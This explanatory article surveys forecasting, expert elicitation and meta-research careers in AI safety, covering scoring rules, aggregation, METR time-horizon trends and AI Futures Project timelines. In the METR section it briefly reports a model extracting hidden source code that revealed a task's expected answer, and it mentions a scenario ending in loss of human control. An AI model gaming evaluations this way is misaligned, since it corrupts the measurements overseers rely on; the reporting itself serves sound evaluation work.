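# Non-technical careers in AI safety: forecasting, expert elicitation and research on the field itself

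## The three kinds of work and the basic tools they share

AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from accidents, misuse or systems that act against their developers' intentions. Many of its researchers study AI models directly. Others estimate how fast AI will advance, how likely a particular harm is and how many people work on preventing it, or judge which programmes deserve money. Researchers, funders and governments need these judgements but cannot get them by studying models.

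These judgements come from three lines of work. Forecasting means assigning a probability, or a range with probabilities, to an outcome that someone can later check. Expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists, usually for quantities that no dataset contains. Field meta-research is the study of the AI safety field's own people, papers, money, priorities and programmes.

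People often call these jobs "non-technical", meaning only that they don't involve training models or running machine-learning experiments. Many do involve statistics, survey design and some code. When Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, advertised for staff on its AI team, the duties ranged from writing questions and organising tournaments to building quantitative models of AI progress.

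### A typical task in each line of work

A forecaster often starts with someone else's concern. For example, a policy analyst may want to know whether Chinese AI developers are catching up with American ones. The forecaster turns this into a question with a date and a written rule for settling it, then answers it by looking up how often similar things have happened before (the base rate), extending the recent trend, and listing events that could break the trend, such as new export rules for chips. The forecaster writes down a probability, such as 30%, with reasons, and changes it when news comes in. Other people usually answer the same question, so someone also has to combine the answers and explain the disagreements. There is demand for this work. Metaculus, for example, ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

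A government office might ask an elicitation researcher how much more damage criminals will do once they can use a new AI system for cyberattacks. Nobody has data on that, so the researcher splits the harm into steps (how many groups try, what share succeed, how much damage each success does), recruits perhaps a dozen security specialists and gives them all the same briefing. Each specialist privately writes down a low, best and high estimate for every step. The researcher then shows the panel the anonymous spread of answers with the reasons for them, collects revised estimates and combines them. Much of the work is in wording the questions. If one specialist takes "attack" to include failed attempts and another does not, their estimates measure different things and can't sensibly be combined.

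A meta-researcher counts or evaluates some part of the field. To count the people who work on AI safety, the researcher first has to decide whether to include doctoral students, or engineers who spend one day a week on safety. The researcher then searches staff pages and publication records, perhaps runs a survey, and estimates how many people the search missed. Evaluating a training fellowship is harder because some of its graduates would have found jobs in AI safety anyway. The researcher therefore tries to estimate the fellowship's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the fellowship and what would have happened without it. One way to do this is to compare the graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

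### Who employs these people

*Forecasting research and implementation*, a career guide from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes two kinds of forecasting work. Some people develop and test methods, and others try to get good methods adopted by organisations that make high-stakes decisions. There are employers for both kinds of work, and several also do elicitation or meta-research. Pay and hiring vary widely among them.

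- The Forecasting Research Institute assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk. It also makes conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome on the assumption that a government adopts a given policy, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, collects data on the computing power, training data and test results of AI models and publishes the trends.
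- AI Impacts studies how machine intelligence will progress and what its effects are likely to be, and has surveyed AI researchers on both.
- The AI Futures Project is a group of at most ten people that started in 2025; 80,000 Hours' *AI Futures Project* lists a scenario called *AI 2027* as its first major publication, along with a tabletop exercise that simulates the development of highly capable AI.
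- Metaculus hosts public questions, combines the answers and runs tournaments for outside clients.
- Good Judgment, a for-profit company, sells the work of forecasters with proven records to clients who bring their own questions.
- SaferAI, a French non-profit, builds quantitative models of the harm that AI systems could cause.
- Funders such as Coefficient Giving employ researchers to compare problems and grants before they advise donors.
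- Think tanks, among them the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use forecasts and expert panels inside policy research.
- Government bodies do some of this work themselves and pay for more of it. Examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services.
- Freelancers forecast on contract, sit on panels for a fee or compete for tournament prizes.

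### Where the methods come from

The oldest of the methods, Delphi, was developed at RAND, which began as an adviser to the US Air Force. In a 1951 study, RAND researchers sent seven experts a questionnaire asking how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. heise online, in *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, reports answers as far apart as 167 and 367. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates the decisive addition to 1953, when he and Olaf Helmer had experts answer in several rounds, with controlled feedback between rounds. Dalkey thought the name Delphi was misleading because the method has little to do with oracles. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) did not describe the experiment openly until a decade later, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. RAND also published one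 of the harshest critiques of the method, Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

Forecasting as a scored competition owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that political experts often predict no better than most other people. From 2011 his team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, using thousands of volunteers recruited online. The volunteers were 83% male, 74% American and forty years old on average, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Each year the project picked out the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that the project won by a wide margin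 every year. They credit spotting talent, training people in probability, working in teams, grouping the best forecasters together, and better formulas for combining forecasts.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The 2% cutoff is arbitrary, and nothing suggests a natural gap between people just above and just below it. Some people would also reach the top 2% in any one year by luck alone, but their accuracy should fall the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* tested for this and found that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions. That is good evidence of skill at geopolitical questions with near deadlines, but it doesn't show how far the skill carries over to AI.

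Surveys of AI researchers go back to the early 1970s, when the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked colleagues how soon machines would reach human-level intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two of the main machine-learning conferences, and later surveys have built on theirs.

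### From a vague question to one that can be settled

Resolution criteria are the written rules for how and when a forecasting question will be settled. Without them, two forecasters can give the same number and mean different things, and nobody can score either forecast.

Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* include what forecasters call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test, because seeing the future would not settle what counts as a goal or who supplied it. For such cases, Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions on the same theme. Instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?", a writer can ask whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking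 by GDP before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP.

The analyst's worry about China needs the same treatment. "Is China catching up in AI?" is too vague for a clairvoyant to check. A testable version could be "At any time in 2027, will a model from a developer with headquarters in mainland China score within three points of the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index?" Epoch AI computes this index, a single figure for each model, from many test results. The fine print has to cover awkward cases. If a Chinese firm takes an American model whose parameters anyone can download and trains it further, the writer might rule that model out. If a developer moves its headquarters to Singapore in June, the writer might go by its address on 1 January. Epoch AI might later revise its scores or stop publishing the index,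 so the criteria should name the date on which to read the table and a substitute source.

Loose wording can make a forecast hard to judge. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won because the bettors had not defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide.

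Precise wording can also cause problems when a question's criteria don't match what it was meant to measure. Metaculus has a much-cited question on when "weakly general AI" will arrive, which requires a single system to meet four criteria. It must pass a conversational Turing test, score 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play. A system could do most office work and still fail because its developer had trained it on too many exam papers, or would not say how many. The forecast date is therefore for when a system meets these criteria, which is different from when general AI arrives.

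Practical rules also favour questions that can be settled by their literal wording. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. Questions about published numbers easily meet that limit, but in AI many of the most convenient published numbers are benchmark scores, which are only loosely related to the things people worry about.

### Scoring a forecast

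The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the question has resolved. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. The original version, which the Good Judgment Project used, adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are exactly twice as high. Scores from different sources can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

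Squaring the gap means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

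Some scoring rules look sensible but aren't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

The logarithmic score is proper as well. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, and higher is better. It parts company with the Brier score at the extremes:

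| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out wrong, their Brier score barely changes, but they lose another 2.3 points under the logarithmic score. The difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand matters for rare events with large consequences, which include much of AI risk. Metaculus wants to forecast such events, so it prefers logarithmic scores.

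Raw scores are a poor measure of skill unless the questions were equally hard. An accurate forecaster who takes on difficult questions can end up with a worse average than a mediocre one who picks easy ones. Metaculus's peer score addresses this by comparing forecasters on the same question. It is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and each other person's, multiplied by 100. If three people give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 to an event that then happens, their logarithmic scores are −2.30, −1.20 and −0.22, and their peer scores are −159, +6 and +153. A positive score means that the forecaster did better than the others did on average, and the peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

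Platforms also have to decide which forecast to score when people change their minds. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so each forecast counts until the forecaster replaces it. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. The zeros stop forecasters from gaming the score, though they look unfair to people who were right. For example, "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only as a yes, so without the zeros forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, whatever they believed.

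Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Checking calibration takes many questions. If someone says 70% and the true rate is 60%, twenty questions are unlikely to reveal the error, because chance alone typically moves the observed share by about ten percentage points either way. With a hundred questions, this variation falls below five points and the error starts to become detectable. People who forecast AI developments rarely have a hundred resolved questions at the same probability, and none of their questions about the 2040s have resolved yet.

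A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose 30% of the questions in a set resolve as yes. A forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster answers 90% to a quarter of the questions and 10% to the rest, and each group resolves as yes at the predicted rate. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better score of 0.09. The second forecaster is much more useful to a decision-maker, so reports on forecasting accuracy should give a Brier or logarithmic score alongside any calibration chart.

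### Combining several forecasts

Aggregation means combining several people's estimates into one. For the same three forecasts, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the mean is 0.40 and the median, the middle value, is 0.30. To find the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.11, 0.43 and 4. Their product is 0.19, and its cube root is 0.575. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.575/1.575, or about 0.37.

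The choice among these methods matters most when some of the forecasts are extreme. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and a well-informed insider puts it at one in a thousand. The mean is about 5%. If the insider says one in ten thousand instead, the mean is still about 5%, so the insider's knowledge barely affects it, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 1.0% to 0.3%. By contrast, *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If one of the two is right, the sensible figure is halfway between them, 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is too low, at 3.2%. The median is the safe choice when a group contains wild answers, and *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends it when there are badly calibrated outliers that the organiser cannot exclude.

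In practice, the formula for combining forecasts often matters less than one would expect from the debate over it. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, a larger gain than any change of formula produced.

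The Good Judgment Project also extremized its combined forecasts, meaning it pushed them towards 0 or 1. The usual method is to raise the combined odds to a power above one. With a power of 2.5, the 0.37 above becomes 0.20. The reasoning is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence and stays cautious, while the group as a whole has grounds for more confidence. Whether extremizing helps seems to depend on the crowd. On the same Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged and made the logarithmic score worse.

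Combining forecasts usually helps. On any question, the Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If the event in the example happens, the three people score 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.447. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0.087, gives 0.36, the score of the mean forecast of 0.40. So the mean never does worse than the members do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. It can do worse than the best member, as it does here, but nobody knows who that is before the event. Dalkey made a similar point about the median, which is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. In his experiments, in which students estimated almanac facts, average error was still falling when groups reached 29 people.

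Averaging does not cancel errors that everyone shares. Dalkey observed that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, and that a bad procedure may pool it. How much this matters depends on how correlated people's errors are. If ten forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the variance of their average error is a tenth of one person's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is 55%, and a hundred forecasters reduce it only to 50.5%. Past a modest size, a group therefore gains almost nothing from another forecaster who reads the same newsletters, but may gain a lot from one with different sources.

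Organisers can protect some independence by hiding the combined forecast at the start, as Metaculus does on many tournament questions, because people could otherwise earn decent scores by copying it. Choosing the members is harder. Dalkey warned that small advisory groups are probably never a random draw from the available experts. AI panels are especially prone to this problem because people who already worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation to estimate its risks. Their answers can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

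## Forecasting AI progress from trends, models and scenarios

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a trend. An analyst collects measurements of past AI models, chooses which period to use, fits a line to the data and extends it into the future. The analyst then adjusts the result for anything that could change the trend, such as a shortage of chips, and publishes it with a range. When the forecast date arrives, someone can check how accurate it was.

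Forecasters publish trend reports, timeline models and scenarios. Trend reports, a speciality of Epoch AI, describe how fast something has been growing, often without predicting what will happen next. Timeline models combine several trends to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as when a company could do without its human programmers. Scenarios describe a possible sequence of events, with dates. The AI Futures Project publishes timeline models and wrote the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*.

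### Collecting the data

Some of the data describe the inputs to AI models, above all the computing power used to train them. Developers often keep this figure secret, so analysts estimate it from the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of training and the share of the chips' capacity in use. For instance, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of capacity, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but this matters little for the trend because the computing power used to train leading models has grown by far more than that.

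Other data describe what the models can do. Test scores are hard to extrapolate because models go from failing nearly all of a test to getting nearly all of it right within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

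METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a more intuitive unit than index points, which mean nothing outside their index. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR measures task length because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

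METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

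p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR measured a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Those two numbers imply a b of about 0.8, and the curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Because GPT-5's time horizon was more than five times longer at 50% than at 80%, a quoted time horizon needs to include the success rate.

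### One extrapolation, worked through

Using version 1.1 of its task suite, released in January, METR (2026) gave a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The second figure is 91 times the first, or about 6.5 doublings. The models were released 986 days apart, so the time horizon doubled about every 151 days on average.

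Using only the endpoints leaves out every model in between, so METR fits a line through all the models that led the field when they came out. The resulting doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. With a doubling time of d days, the time horizon a year after Opus 4.5 is 320 × 2^(365/d) minutes. The last column of the table shows when each trend would reach 167 hours, roughly a working month.

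| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time horizon after one year | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

Each window is defensible. The longest has the most data, but its earliest models, such as GPT-2, have little in common with current ones. The shortest covers the period in which developers began training models to reason at length before answering, but it contains few models, so one unusual release can shift the trend line. Ryan Greenblatt faced the same choice of window a few months earlier in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

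The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Even if the doubling time were exactly 130.8 days, that interval would imply a time horizon of 20 to 84 hours a year later.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

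Epoch AI's index provides a partial check on METR's estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This almost exactly matches METR's middle figure, but the rule of thumb comes from models in METR's own sample, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

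### Comparing the extrapolation with later measurements

For most of 2026, nobody could have checked this extrapolation, because all three answers lie above 16 hours, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above that level were unreliable. The suite had too few hard tasks. Only 31 tasks in it would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

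As models began to pass most of the tasks, small decisions in the analysis also mattered more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one error in its curve-fitting had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

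Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a new task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is roughly 110 days.

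The measurement, a working week of about 40 hours, falls between the middle and fastest trends when models are dated by release, as they are in METR's trend lines. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, and over that period the three doubling times give about 14, 24 and 49 hours. The 37 hours in the middle row of the table is closer to the measurement, but it covers a longer period. The comparison is still rough, because the new suite contains different tasks and the lengths of the longest ones are estimates.

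The new suite also includes work that needs judgement, and models did much worse on it. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend is therefore mainly forecasting performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

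### Adjusting a trend and grading the forecast

Before publishing, a forecaster should ask what has been driving the trend and whether it can continue. If developers have been buying much more computing power each year, for example, the forecaster should consider when money, electricity or chip production will run short. Progress could instead accelerate if AI speeds up research on better AI.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how she adjusted a trend-based forecast for recent progress. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent progress looked faster, though she wasn't sure that it was, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

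Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. If the working week reported in November is right, the result is near the upper end of her range. A single miss like that would be acceptable, since one result in five should land above the 80th percentile. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, and Cotra acknowledges with the "again" in her title that she had underestimated AI before.

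### From a trend to a date: timeline models

To predict when AI will reach a milestone from a trend in time horizons, forecasters need to decide how long a time horizon the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The AI Futures Model is based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The modellers project the growth of effective compute, use data from past AI models to estimate how time horizons rise with it, and choose the time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder. They then use the model to forecast when AI will reach that time horizon. The model also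 includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the time horizon grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. One argument for superexponential growth is that an AI able to manage a one-year project may need few extra skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require several.

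A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. Naam gives an 80% time horizon of 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The table shows how many months it would take for that horizon to grow to one or three working years, counting 2,000 hours a year and ignoring the feedback loop.

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months throughout | 49 months | 58 months |
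| 4 months throughout | 36 months | 42 months |
| 5.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 34 months | 37 months |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 24 months | 27 months |

The same measurement gives answers ranging from two years to almost five. If the doubling time stays constant, tripling the required time horizon adds six to nine months. If each doubling is shorter than the last, tripling it adds only about three months, and the time horizon would become infinite after 40 or 55 months, which is one reason many people distrust that curve. A METR researcher has published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model (METR 2026, February progress report).

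### *AI 2027* and its grades

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI agents do more and more of its research. The company fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, the developers race ahead and humanity loses control, and in the other they slow down and keep control.

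Writing a scenario makes forecasters work out how their assumptions fit together. If the company's AI improves every month, for example, they have to say where the company gets its chips and what the Chinese government is doing meanwhile. But a detailed story is unlikely to come true in full. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is only about 11%. Readers can therefore reasonably treat *AI 2027* as one illustration of a fast future, and judge it mainly on the pace of progress it assumed.

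Outsiders began checking that pace within months. In the replies to tdo, one commenter compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with the scenario's superexponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. Another pointed out that scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, reached 85% by the end of August in the scenario, but the best actual score by then was about 75%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a measure took eight months to make a gain that the scenario predicted would take four, its pace was 50%. They put the overall pace at roughly 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In July they added that preliminary analysis of newer data pointed to about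 75%.

The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the grades. Averaging by category of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the second method a worse indicator and chose the less flattering number, which counts in their favour. But they were grading their own predictions, and other graders might have rated "most qualitative predictions" lower.

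The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress, not counting any help from AI, to be slower than this simple calculation implies, because they thought growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would slow.

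### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026 and gave its reasons each time. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's version 1.1 and added newly tested models. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

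The shorter doubling time is better supported than the lower requirement, because it came partly from new measurements that other people can check, while the lower requirement was a personal judgement about what one AI model seemed able to do. With a constant doubling time, the two changes together shorten the wait in the table above from 58 months to 36.

In August the group changed its method more than its dates, which moved only slightly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. The three added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up the companies'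 software engineers.

They preferred the speed-up method, which extrapolates how much faster people work with AI than without it. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, a gain of 0.5, and the gain doubles every six months. After two years the gain is 8, so the engineers work nine times as fast as they would without AI. This measure is closer to the milestone than a test score because it concerns real work at the relevant companies. But someone still has to decide what speed-up would count as full automation, and the speed-up is hard to measure because nobody sees how fast the same engineers would have worked without AI.

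The largest change came in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it reported that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

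All of the update's authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This milestone comes after the automated coder and is reached when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

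The earlier grades of 65% and 75% covered many public measures, while the November calculation, which put progress five months ahead of the scenario, concerned how much AI speeds up research and was based on one company, Anthropic. Despite the apparent contradiction, both could be right if AI research accelerated late in 2026 or if Anthropic's progress was unusual.

The November evidence warrants caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check METR's central estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. The estimate also depends on a handful of recent AI models. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models to the data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.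 Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. Mowshowitz also expected fast progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed with the direction of the general shift towards shorter timelines, but worried that some people were taking it too far. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

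### Objections to timeline models

Critics often object that forecasters choose the shape of the curve. METR replies that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also rejects the logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. The same difficulty applies to acceleration, because the early part of a superexponential curve can also look exponential.

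Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the thermometer. Going from a one-hour to a two-hour time horizon may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from one month to two. If Lewis is right, nobody can say whether AI capability in general is accelerating, because the answer depends on the measure. The objection matters less for narrower forecasts. Forecasting when AI will reach a 100-hour time horizon requires only that this measure keeps growing regularly, though it leaves open what such an AI could do.

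The most practical objection is that test tasks differ from real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions the tasks' realism, and METR accepts much of the criticism. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. The human completion times it uses are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project well. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks did. The AI Futures Project agreed that the time-horizon trend had flaws, but in April Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

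Since then, AI companies have released data on their own work. Naam uses this data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times higher. Forecasters had expected a gap because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but not one this large.

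The gap matters more if it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would delay real-world automation by about 18 months compared with the chart. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, similarly advises them to watch the slope of the curve more than its current level. But Naam argues that the slope differs too. He finds that between June and October, the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

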